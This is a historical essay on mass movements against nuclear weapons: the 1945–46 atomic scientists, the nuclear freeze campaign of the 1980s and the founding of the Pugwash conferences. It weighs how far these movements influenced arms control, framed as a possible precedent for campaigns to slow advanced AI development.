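# Mass movements against nuclear weapons: what they achieved and what they suggest for AI

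## Nuclear weapons, arms treaties and three waves of opposition

The United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, in the secret Manhattan Project, and dropped two of them on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. For the next four decades the two countries competed to build more and better nuclear weapons, while scientists and ordinary citizens in many countries organised against them. *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (von Hippel, 2025) reports that world stocks of warheads have since fallen by about 85 per cent. Historians still disagree about how much credit the opponents deserve for that fall and the treaties that came before it. The dispute now has a new audience because campaigners who want to slow the development of the most capable AI systems cite the anti-nuclear movements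 as a precedent.

### Why the arms race was hard to stop

Each government could reason that it would fall behind if it stopped building while its rival continued, and that a few more weapons would give it a margin of safety even if its rival stopped. Both therefore had grounds to build even if both would have preferred to stop. Defensive measures could also fuel the competition. When the Soviet Union began to place anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to destroy incoming missiles, around Moscow in 1962–63, the United States developed missiles that each carried several warheads. Von Hippel notes that the Soviet Union built 64 interceptors and the United States responded with thousands of extra warheads.

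An agreement could break this pattern only if each side could check that the other was keeping it, which negotiators call verification. This was difficult because the Soviet Union was a closed society whose leaders distrusted foreign inspectors, and American officials would not rely on Soviet promises. In the test ban talks, the United States demanded at least eight on-site inspections a year, more than the Soviet Union would allow, so underground testing continued.

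Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons, whereas disarmament reduces or abolishes them. A bilateral measure binds both the United States and the Soviet Union, while a unilateral measure binds only one side. Five treaties matter most for judging what the movements achieved.

| Year | Treaty | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground |
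| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Barred the spread of nuclear weapons to further states; set no ceiling on existing arsenals |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Restricted American and Soviet missile defences and ruled out nationwide ones |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range |
| 1991 | Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) | Capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 6,000 |

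Only the last two required the superpowers to give up offensive weapons they already had. Both sides had come down to the START ceiling by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Arms Control Legacy of Ronald Reagan*.

### Three waves

Two historians of the period, Boyer (1998) in *Fallout* and Lawrence Wittner in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, each count three waves of opposition to nuclear weapons. Scientists from the Manhattan Project led the first, in 1945–46. The second began in 1954, after an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout (radioactive material that falls from the air after a nuclear explosion) on a Japanese fishing boat, and lasted until the test ban of 1963. The third, from about 1979 to 1987, included the American freeze campaign, which called for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

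None of the three waves lasted. Wittner attributes the first wave's decline to the Cold War. He attributes the second's partly to its own success, since many activists stopped campaigning once they had a treaty, and partly to the Vietnam War, which drew others away. Much of the rise and fall was in salience, meaning how important people think an issue is, as distinct from which side they take.

### The atomic scientists, 1945–46

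Organised dissent began before the United States had used the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, a panel advising President Harry Truman, concluded that the military should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The news soon reached the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, one of the Manhattan Project's main sites. There, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), which recounts these events, the physicist James Franck and six colleagues formed their own committee.

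Ten days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) completed *The Franck Report*, in which they considered how the United States might protect itself alone and rejected each option. Secrecy would protect the country for a few years at most, because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. Cornering the world's uranium would fail, because a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have some. A bigger stockpile would not bring safety either, since a rival who feared being outgunned might strike first. That left an international agreement, with inspectors to ration uranium ore or to account for every pound mined. They thought a lack of trust stood in the way of such an agreement, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy what trust there was. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

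They also argued that if agreement was hopeless, the United States should delay revealing the bomb for as long as it could, to lengthen its lead. They guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet test came four years later. The report's forecast holds up well, but the report did not change the decision.

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then petitioned Truman directly. An early draft, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked him to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard softened the demand to widen support. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, allowed the bombs to be used if Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard and 69 others signed it. According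 to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, which reproduces the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima. Two later lists in the government's files classify the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often record when their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials drew up the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it.

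Once the bomb was public knowledge, the scientists could talk to people outside the project. The fullest first-hand account is by Willy Higinbotham, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. His daughter compiled it in Higinbotham and Schletter (2015), *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* About 60 people came to a first meeting at Los Alamos on 20 August 1945, and about 500 came to a second on 30 August, where they founded the Association of Los Alamos Scientists. They agreed on a message of three claims: there was no secret to keep, there was no defence, and the world needed international control. Edward Teller, later a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, accepted the first two but refused the third because he considered it a political conclusion, not a technical one. Szilard replied that nobody should shout "fire" in a crowded theatre without telling people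 where the exits are. Colleagues in Chicago founded a sister group in September and began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December (University of Chicago Library, *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955*, 2007).

### The fight for civilian control

The new groups found a target in the May-Johnson bill, introduced in Congress on 3 October 1945. The War Department had helped to draft the bill, and Truman had endorsed it. It would have placed all atomic research under a commission open to military officers. According to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021), it also carried prison terms of up to ten years for breaching its secrecy rules. Senior scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many junior scientists did not, and they grew angrier when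 the House committee decided to hold a single day of hearings.

By 31 October people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. They were mostly young. Drueding (2004) found in *The Natural Business of a Scientist* that only six of the 23 delegates at the federation's office in November were 35 or older. They took turns visiting the capital to brief senators. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that scientists had flooded the House committee with protests and that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

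The scientists' allies included the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau, the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a trade union federation, according to the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The committee added a second day of hearings. By the end of November, Truman had withdrawn his support, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill much closer to what the scientists wanted.

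Higinbotham meanwhile opened membership to all scientists, because he expected the Manhattan Project veterans to drift back to their universities, and the body became the Federation of American Scientists. It stayed small, with nearly 2,500 members by 1948 according to its *Our History* and a peak of some 3,000 according to Wittner. But its first book, *One World or None*, sold 100,000 copies at a dollar each, according to the federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007). Albert Einstein chaired a separate Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which appealed in November 1946 for $1 million for public education and disbanded in 1951 (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

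Congress passed McMahon's bill only after changing the version the scientists had backed. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The historian Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military chief, had leaked the story, and that it badly hurt the opponents of secrecy. In April the Senate committee added a Military Liaison Committee and a new legal category of secret, "restricted data". The House then made death the maximum penalty for betraying such data. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

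This was the first wave's clearest success. A bill backed by the President and the Army collapsed in Congress within two months of the scientists' campaign against it. The scientists had help from an ambitious senator and from John Snyder, a Truman aide who drew up his own list of the bill's faults, but the bill probably wouldn't have failed so fast without them. They changed who ran the weapons programme, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put no limit on how many bombs the commission could make. Even civilian custody of the finished weapons was temporary, and from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

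### The failure of international control

The scientists cared more about the third part of their message, international control, but they failed to achieve it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for it between July 1944 and June 1946. The most ambitious was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer did much to shape. It proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and run the plants that could make bomb material, so that no nation would have a legitimate reason to operate them.

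Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose as negotiator, presented a modified version on 14 June. It added fixed punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and setting up enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 30 December the UN commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*), but the plan failed within weeks.

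International control of nuclear weapons may never have had a chance. Wellerstein argues that any workable scheme would have required Stalin to open up Soviet society while he was secretly building a bomb, though Wellerstein does not put all the blame on the Soviets. The scientists' methods were also poorly suited to the problem, because they could get wide coverage in American newspapers and win over American senators, but, as Drueding observes, public support at home did little to move foreign leaders.

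The movement then shrank. Investigators looking for communists went after prominent members, and the movement's own leaders began telling colleagues to keep political opinions apart from scientific facts, repeating Teller's old objection. By 1950, Drueding concludes, financial and political trouble had essentially shut the movement down, although the Federation itself survived. Wittner credits the scientists and their allies with a longer-lasting effect, a stigma on the bomb that made it harder for governments to use again. That may be true, but it is hard to test because many other things also discouraged its use. Looking back near the end of his life, Higinbotham claimed only "some minor successes" and credited Soviet leaders with winding down the arms race.

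### What "achieved" can mean

In June and July 1945 the Chicago scientists tried private persuasion, sending confidential papers up the chain of command, without success. From October they relied on public pressure and defeated a bill. This suggests that public pressure worked better, but the comparison is imperfect because a peacetime bill is easier to stop than a wartime military decision. Von Hippel similarly concludes from later cases that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Scientists led the 1945 campaign with support from citizens' groups, whereas citizens led the freeze campaign and scientists lent it their authority.

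Arguments about what such movements achieved often turn on the word itself, which can mean four things:

- A movement can change opinion, by winning people over or by raising the issue's salience.
- It can change official language, as when a president who has talked of winning a nuclear war begins to talk of preventing one. This may be a first step towards a new policy. It may also be co-optation, in which a government borrows a movement's words or part of its programme in a way that weakens it.
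- It can be followed by a change in policy, such as a treaty or a cancelled weapon.
- It can produce a change in policy that would not have happened otherwise. This is counterfactual influence, and it is much the hardest to show.

The defeat of the May-Johnson bill arguably fits the fourth sense. Few later episodes are as simple, and there are four rival explanations for them. The first is that mass protest restrained governments. David Cortright, a scholar and long-time disarmament advocate, writes for the Kroc Institute that progress on nuclear limits has usually come from social protest and organised political advocacy. The second credits private talks between scientists from the two blocs, a form of Track II diplomacy (unofficial contacts between well-placed people from rival states). The third credits independent experts who argued in public and gave Congress and the press technical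 reasons to reject weapons.

The fourth account credits military strength and leaders' choices. The best-known version is about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's 1983 programme for a missile shield partly based in space. Former Reagan officials have said that SDI made Moscow more willing to negotiate by confronting it with costs it could not sustain, although the Arms Control Association notes that the administration did not argue this publicly at the time. The accounts can overlap. Von Hippel, for example, uses the first three to explain the 1972 treaty. He says American scientists privately persuaded Soviet colleagues that missile defences were counterproductive, while in the United States suburban residents objected to nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes and Congress began to listen to scientists who criticised the system.

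## The nuclear freeze campaign and the case that mass protest restrained governments

The case that mass protest restrained governments rests heavily on the American freeze campaign. The campaign began with a four-page paper in April 1980, and by the end of 1982 about a third of American voters had seen a freeze proposal on their ballots. It never got the agreement it wanted. Historians who credit it argue that it worked indirectly, by making President Ronald Reagan's nuclear build-up so politically damaging to him that he changed course.

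### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg came to arms control by accident, through a temporary typing job she took in 1968 at a new peace research institute in Stockholm. She recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987) that she couldn't believe what she was typing, and that everything a citizen needed to know about the subject was already public. By 1979 she was studying for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and speaking to American peace groups, which she found small, weak and divided. Some opposed a single new weapon, while others wanted total disarmament. The Senate was then considering SALT II, a treaty that capped the number of long-range missiles and bombers on each side. Forsberg thought it feeble because it eliminated none of the new weapons, and she found it absurd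 that even a treaty that weak was in trouble.

In December 1979 Forsberg had ten minutes to address about 600 activists at a meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation. She urged them to unite behind a single, moderately ambitious demand, arguing that campaigns against single weapons were too small to bring people out and that most people thought total disarmament utopian. According to Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the main groups behind the meeting were already promoting a halt by the United States alone, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if the halt also bound the Soviet Union. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* in 1982, she said the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

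Her own institute and three religious peace groups published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" the following April. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*, a hostile critique, reprinted the call's central passage, in which Forsberg proposed "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons" and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* gives the details from her later writing. Both countries would stop making plutonium and uranium-235 for weapons, stop testing and assembling warheads, and stop testing, building and deploying nuclear missiles. They could repair existing weapons or replace them with the same model, but not improve them. Submarines were exempt as long as any replacement carried existing missiles.

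The freeze covered everything at once for technical reasons as well as popular appeal. If a treaty limits only some weapons, both sides can put their effort into the rest. If it bans deployment but not production, each side can stockpile weapons in case the treaty breaks down. Much of the freeze's effect would come from the ban on missile tests, because engineers cannot make significant advances without test firings, and commanders would slowly lose confidence that their existing missiles could hit the other side's silos. Forsberg cared about this because the next generation of missiles, including the American MX, might be accurate enough to destroy missiles on the ground. A government that fears losing its missiles has a reason to launch them first.

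She also thought the moment was right for a freeze. The Texas Observer (1982) quoted her as saying that each side had advantages in particular weapons but neither could disarm the other with a first strike, and that this was "a stable balance". A freeze would preserve that balance while the two governments negotiated reductions.

Reagan rejected the premise that the two sides were roughly equal. He said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority", which a freeze would make permanent. Other critics accepted the premise but expected a comprehensive freeze to take years to negotiate, and they feared it would draw attention away from SALT II. Verification was also difficult. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982), in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, judged that each side could monitor the other's deployments fairly easily from a distance, but production was much harder to monitor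 without inspectors on the ground. Forsberg's supporters had replies to most of this, but the campaign never settled on one authoritative, detailed version of the proposal. Its short, simple text helped with recruiting but left the hard questions to any future negotiators.

### A plan for 1980 to 1984

Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up a four-year plan. The campaign would win over the peace groups, then the major interest groups, then "Middle America" through a large public education programme, and only then enter elections. Forsberg asked 40 or 50 national peace organisations to reprint the Call in their newsletters or post it to their local chapters, and by December 1980 several hundred thousand copies had gone out. Local activists then took it to town councils, school boards and garden clubs. The campaign left Congress alone, on the theory that members should hear about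 the freeze from their constituents first.

Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for refusing to cooperate with the Vietnam draft, started collecting signatures in western Massachusetts in January 1980, before the Call came out. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* traces his inspiration to a freeze amendment that Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed for SALT II. Kehler and his colleagues gathered over 12,000 signatures and put the freeze on the November ballot in three state senate districts. Wittner reports that the national leaders were dismayed, because an early defeat could have ended the campaign.

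The freeze won in 59 of the area's 62 towns, according to Wittner. Maar reports 30 of 33, but he counts only the communities that Reagan carried in the presidential election on the same day. The two counts are consistent because all three towns that voted no were Reagan towns. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, gives 59 per cent, which is the share of voters rather than towns. The results in the Reagan towns suggest that many people voted both for a candidate who promised more weapons and for a halt to building them.

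In March 1981 activists met at Georgetown University in Washington to set up the national campaign. Some wanted the freeze for its own sake. Others, including Forsberg, saw it as an opening for a wider challenge to militarism, and some of them also wanted the campaign to oppose American military interventions abroad. The conference decided to campaign for the freeze alone. The historian Bradford Martin (2011), in Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, quotes Forsberg as wanting a "very middle class" movement. The organisers turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups, put the headquarters in St. Louis, and made Kehler national coordinator.

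### The peak in 1982

The national press ignored the campaign for almost two years. Forsberg described "a dead, dead silence" that ended only when Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey announced a freeze resolution in early 1982. The campaign came to the press conference with a map that had a dot for every major local centre, and reporters began covering activity that had been going on for months.

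| Date | Test of support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in western Massachusetts | Won in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1981 | Town meetings in Vermont and New Hampshire | Passed in 16 |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Passed in 159 of 180 |
| June 1982 | Rally in New York | 750,000 to 1 million people |
| 1982 | National petition | More than 2.3 million signatures |
| September and November 1982 | Statewide referenda | Won in 9 of 10 states |
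| 1983 | Average of five opinion polls | 72 per cent for, 20 per cent against |
| By November 1983 | Official endorsements | Over 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures |

The rally on 12 June, timed for a United Nations session on disarmament, was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then, but its size is less certain than some of the other figures. Martin gives about 750,000 and Wittner nearly a million. Cortright's article gives a million in the text and 750,000 in a photo caption. None of them describes how anyone counted the crowd, so there is no good reason to prefer the higher figure, although campaigners usually cite it.

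The referenda are better evidence, because officials counted the votes. Wisconsin voted in September and nine other states in November, and only Arizona rejected the freeze. Wittner also counts votes in the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, with the freeze losing in three of the local votes. Lowenthal and Freedman, writing within weeks of the election, listed only 28 state and local contests in November, of which the freeze won 25. On either count, the freeze won about nine times in ten. About 18 million people voted on the question, according to Martin, and 60 per cent of them supported the freeze.

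That is a clear win, but 12 points below the average in the polls. In California, where Reagan and his officials campaigned against the measure, it passed by only 52 to 48. Support evidently softened when voters heard the other side, and one New York Times/CBS poll showed why. In it, 72 per cent favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when the pollsters asked about a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead. Most Americans wanted the arms race to stop on equal terms, and Forsberg and Reagan disagreed about whether the terms were equal. Some of the movement's own leaders described its support as "a mile wide and an inch deep".

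Forsberg insisted that Reagan had not created the movement, and it did begin before he took office, but his administration helped it grow. Its officials spoke of surviving a nuclear war with enough shovels, or of firing a nuclear weapon as a warning, while they asked for the largest peacetime increase in military spending the country had seen. Cortright notes that by September 1981, 70 per cent of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave the administration "ironic" credit for creating the conditions for the revolt. Large anti-missile protests in Western Europe probably also helped the movement grow.

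### Churches, doctors and unions

The plan's second stage, winning over established organisations, went better than expected. Hundreds of national bodies endorsed the freeze, including the American Nurses Association and the U.S. Conference of Mayors. Many of them had never before taken a position on defence.

Cortright considers religious groups the most important of these constituencies. The National Council of Churches, most large Protestant denominations and the Synagogue Council of America supported the freeze. Evangelicals were divided. The preacher Billy Graham supported it, while Jerry Falwell, founder of the conservative Moral Majority, bought newspaper advertisements mocking "freezeniks". A Gallup poll found evangelicals in favour by more than three to one, so Falwell seems to have disagreed with most of his own constituency. In March 1983, Reagan argued against the freeze in his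 "evil empire" speech to the National Association of Evangelicals.

The Catholic bishops mattered most. In November 1982, 276 of them met in Washington to debate a draft pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, and they issued the final version, *The Challenge of Peace*, in 1983. In it they condemned the arms race, called for public resistance to talk of "winnable" nuclear wars, and accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. Wittner and Maar both count the Catholic Church among the freeze's supporters. Cortright points out that the bishops never endorsed the campaign's proposal by name, but they called for immediate bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons, which was the same proposal in almost the same words.

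The bishops' support was valuable because it was hard to portray them as radicals or as dupes of Moscow, the charge that Reagan made against the campaign's organisers. It also mattered because Catholics were swing voters. Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter among them by only 47 per cent to 46 in 1980, and the Republicans lost ground with them in the 1982 elections. But in the same letter the bishops condemned abortion and asked peace activists who disagreed with the Church about it to think again, so they were not simply allies of the left.

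Doctors explained what the weapons would do. Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, helped to revive the dormant Physicians for Social Responsibility, which distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a film about the effects of a nuclear explosion on San Francisco. Campaigners in California showed it in schools, colleges and community halls. The film frightened viewers, and the freeze petition gave them something to do about it. Forsberg had planned to combine the two from the start, because she believed that people who heard only about the danger would despair.

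Unions were slower to back the freeze, since American labour had generally been hawkish during the Cold War. Twenty-five national unions backed it. The AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation, declined to support the California measure in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II first, but by October 1983 it was calling for a freeze.

Seeking broad support had drawbacks, which were clearest in California. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who financed much of the campaign there, had the organisers add an assurance that the United States would check Soviet compliance. He also had them delete a passage on moving money from nuclear weapons to social needs, because polls suggested that it might lose them nearly 10 per cent of voters. The final margin was four points, so he may well have been right. But the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and local activists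 complained that this had not built a network that could produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice.

### Congress, the 1984 election and the decline

Politicians started the fourth stage, electoral politics, too early. On 10 March 1982 Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution in the Senate, and Markey and Silvio Conte introduced an identical one in the House. It was already weaker than the Call. It had no legal force and left the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. Cortright writes that the campaign had little choice but to go along, though it had meant to spend years building local strength before proposing legislation.

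In August 1982, opponents of the freeze offered the House a substitute, similar to a proposal Reagan had endorsed, under which the superpowers would first reduce their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. The House adopted it by 204 votes to 202. The substitute, which campaigners called the "phony freeze", let opponents avoid arguing against a freeze outright while allowing both sides to go on building weapons before it took effect.

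The November elections gave freeze supporters about 26 more votes in the House, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. By then opponents had amended it heavily. The final version made a negotiated freeze one objective of the arms talks already under way. The freeze would cover only weapons for which the two countries could agree on verification, and it would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time. Meanwhile, the United States would keep up a vigorous programme of weapons research and "safety-related improvements". Supporters and opponents both claimed victory. Within weeks Congress also approved money for the MX, one of the missiles that a freeze was supposed to stop. Representatives could evidently vote for both without expecting their constituents to object.

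The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze on 31 October 1983, voting 58 to 40 to set aside an amendment by Kennedy. Its backers had expected to lose and mainly wanted senators on the record before an election year. That December the campaign's national conference chose a tougher approach, pressing Congress to cut off money for nuclear tests and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped as well. Because this cutoff would have had real force, members of Congress could no longer back the freeze and also vote for the MX missile, and the campaign lost support.

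The campaign suffered other setbacks in 1983. In March Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which gave him his own answer to public fear of nuclear war. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. Wittner also reports that press coverage fell rapidly after 1983. This probably hurt the campaign more than it would have hurt an older organisation with a settled membership, because so much of the campaign's growth had followed the burst of publicity in early 1982.

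The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform. They promised a temporary halt to several kinds of testing and deployment from the first day of a new presidency, followed by a negotiated freeze. Their candidate, Walter Mondale, had long supported a freeze, but he lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan.

Historians disagree about what that result did to the movement. Cortright quotes the claim in Maar's later book *Freeze!* (2022) that it caused "irreparable damage", and argues that this is overstated. Membership of older groups such as SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, kept rising. A parallel campaign helped to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and Congress eventually voted to stop funding nuclear tests. Cortright is persuasive about the wider movement, but the freeze campaign itself faded, and in 1987 it merged with SANE to form the organisation now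 called Peace Action.

The 1984 election shows that the freeze was a low priority for many of its supporters. Around seven in ten Americans told pollsters that they wanted a freeze, yet a great many of them voted for Reagan, who opposed it. The election was hardly a referendum on the freeze, though, because Mondale did not make arms control a defining issue and Reagan had spent the year presenting himself as a man of peace.

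### From protest to policy

Wittner, Cortright and Maar nevertheless think the campaign succeeded, and they make broadly the same argument. Reagan arrived in office having opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors had negotiated. Protest then threatened the budget for his weapons build-up in Congress, and perhaps his re-election. The administration responded by promising peace and negotiation, which it then came under pressure to deliver, particularly from members of Congress with freeze supporters in their districts. Its negotiating positions softened, and arms reduction treaties followed. Wittner adds that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took many of his ideas from the Western peace movement, so Reagan faced pressure from the Soviet side as well as at home.

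The movement's size does not establish even that opposing it was politically risky. A president can ignore 72 per cent of the public if few of them will change their vote, and in 1984 few did. But there is good evidence that officials feared the movement at the time, which matters more than its size. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner in 1999 that the White House had seen the freeze as a threat to congressional support for new weapons and potentially to Reagan's re-election in 1984. The administration also sent officials around the country to speak against the referenda, which it would probably not have done if it had considered the movement harmless. This evidence covers only 1982 and 1983, however. The first big treaty came in 1987, by which time the campaign was too weak to continue on its own.

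The freeze campaign's effect on weapons budgets is less certain. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the freeze with the votes of December 1982 in which Congress refused to fund immediate production of the MX. They call this the first time that a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapon. But the MX also faced opposition that Lowenthal and Freedman describe as unrelated to the freeze. They record that a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 in March 1982 to withhold money for making and deploying the missile until the administration decided where to base it. To credit the movement with the December votes, a historian would have to show that members of Congress changed their minds because of it, and the size of the June rally is not evidence of that.

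On 17 April 1982, about five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. He used the line again in his 1984 State of the Union address. The timing makes it likely that the protests prompted this change in language, but its purpose is less clear. Some White House aides recommended co-opting the movement, and Cortright himself writes that Reagan won in 1984 partly by doing so. If that was the purpose, the new language may have let Reagan keep his policy for longer by calming the people who most wanted it changed.

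The argument therefore most needs evidence from elsewhere for the step from language to policy. The order of events complicates that step, because Reagan had already proposed in 1981 that both sides give up their medium-range missiles in Europe, and his administration had announced new talks on long-range weapons that autumn, months before the national press noticed the freeze. Maar reasonably replies that most observers thought those offers were designed to fail. But when and why Reagan began to mean them can be answered only from his administration's internal record. The most suggestive item Wittner cites is a remark Reagan made to Secretary of State George Shultz in the autumn of 1983. He said that if "things get hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. This ties his thinking to public pressure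 fairly directly, but it is a single remark, made two years before he had a Soviet partner willing to negotiate on those lines.

How much the movement achieved also depends on the standard used. Wittner makes the boldest claim, that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, when the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new weapons. Martin answers that production and deployment did not halt in the 1980s and that several new weapons entered service after the movement faded. The later halt came as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is difficult to credit it mostly to an American campaign that peaked in 1982.

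More modest versions of the claim that protest restrained governments are easier to defend. *Disarmament Movements in the United States*, an assessment from the mid-1980s, concludes that Reagan won a series of close votes in Congress on the freeze and on weapons funding but changed his rhetoric and his position on arms control. The sociologist David Meyer credits anti-nuclear movements in general with helping to put "some brakes" on the arms race. If Reagan's early policies swelled the movement, then part of its effect was to push an unusually hawkish administration back towards the arms control that earlier presidents had practised. That would be a real achievement, but it wouldn't explain the treaties of 1987 and 1991, which went further than anything those presidents had signed.

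## The Pugwash conferences and the case for private talks between scientists

While the freeze campaign put public pressure on governments, the founders of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought scientists from the Eastern and Western blocs together in closed meetings and counted on them to take what they learned back to people in power. The meetings began in 1957 and still continue. Participants credit them with a part in most of the major arms treaties of the Cold War, but historians have found this hard to confirm or refute, partly because the scientists worked discreetly.

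### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a statement on the hydrogen bomb to a packed audience in London. Ten scientists had signed it with him: Albert Einstein, Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Leopold Infeld, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Joseph Rotblat and Hideki Yukawa. Nine of the eleven signatories, all but Infeld and Rotblat, had Nobel Prizes, as Kraft and Sachse (2020) note in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. Rotblat was a Polish-born physicist who had left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

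The signers warned that the new weapon threatened human survival and that fallout from tests was already a danger. They appealed to governments to settle their disputes peacefully and asked scientists to "assemble in conference" to discuss the threat. Russell, a firm anti-communist, had worked out the text with Joliot-Curie, a prominent French communist, so the manifesto was a small example of the cooperation it recommended. But no Soviet scientist signed, and the only signer from the Eastern bloc was Infeld, who was Polish.

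### Cyrus Eaton's money

Russell and his allies planned to hold the conference in New Delhi in December 1956, but the Suez crisis forced them to cancel. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, who had written to Russell as soon as he heard of the manifesto. Eaton paid for travel, food and lodging at his estate in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four scientists from the Soviet Union, met there in July 1957. They called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests.

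The official count of 22 participants leaves out Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist who also took part. The organisers agreed with him that he would not be listed as an official participant, because they wanted the meeting to look more centrist than it was. The 22 included a law professor and a psychiatrist.

The organisers took similar care over Eaton. Since 1955 he had been holding his own conferences at Pugwash for educators, diplomats and writers. His guests talked behind closed doors, spoke for themselves rather than for institutions, and went boating or played croquet between sessions. The scientists kept much of this format. But Eaton was an outspoken critic of American foreign policy. On television in May 1958 he compared the FBI to the Gestapo, and in September 1959 he urged the Pugwash committee to endorse the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament.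 Eugene Rabinowitch, the biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, turned him down, arguing that the conferences could attract scientists from both blocs only if they avoided public statements that seemed to favour one side.

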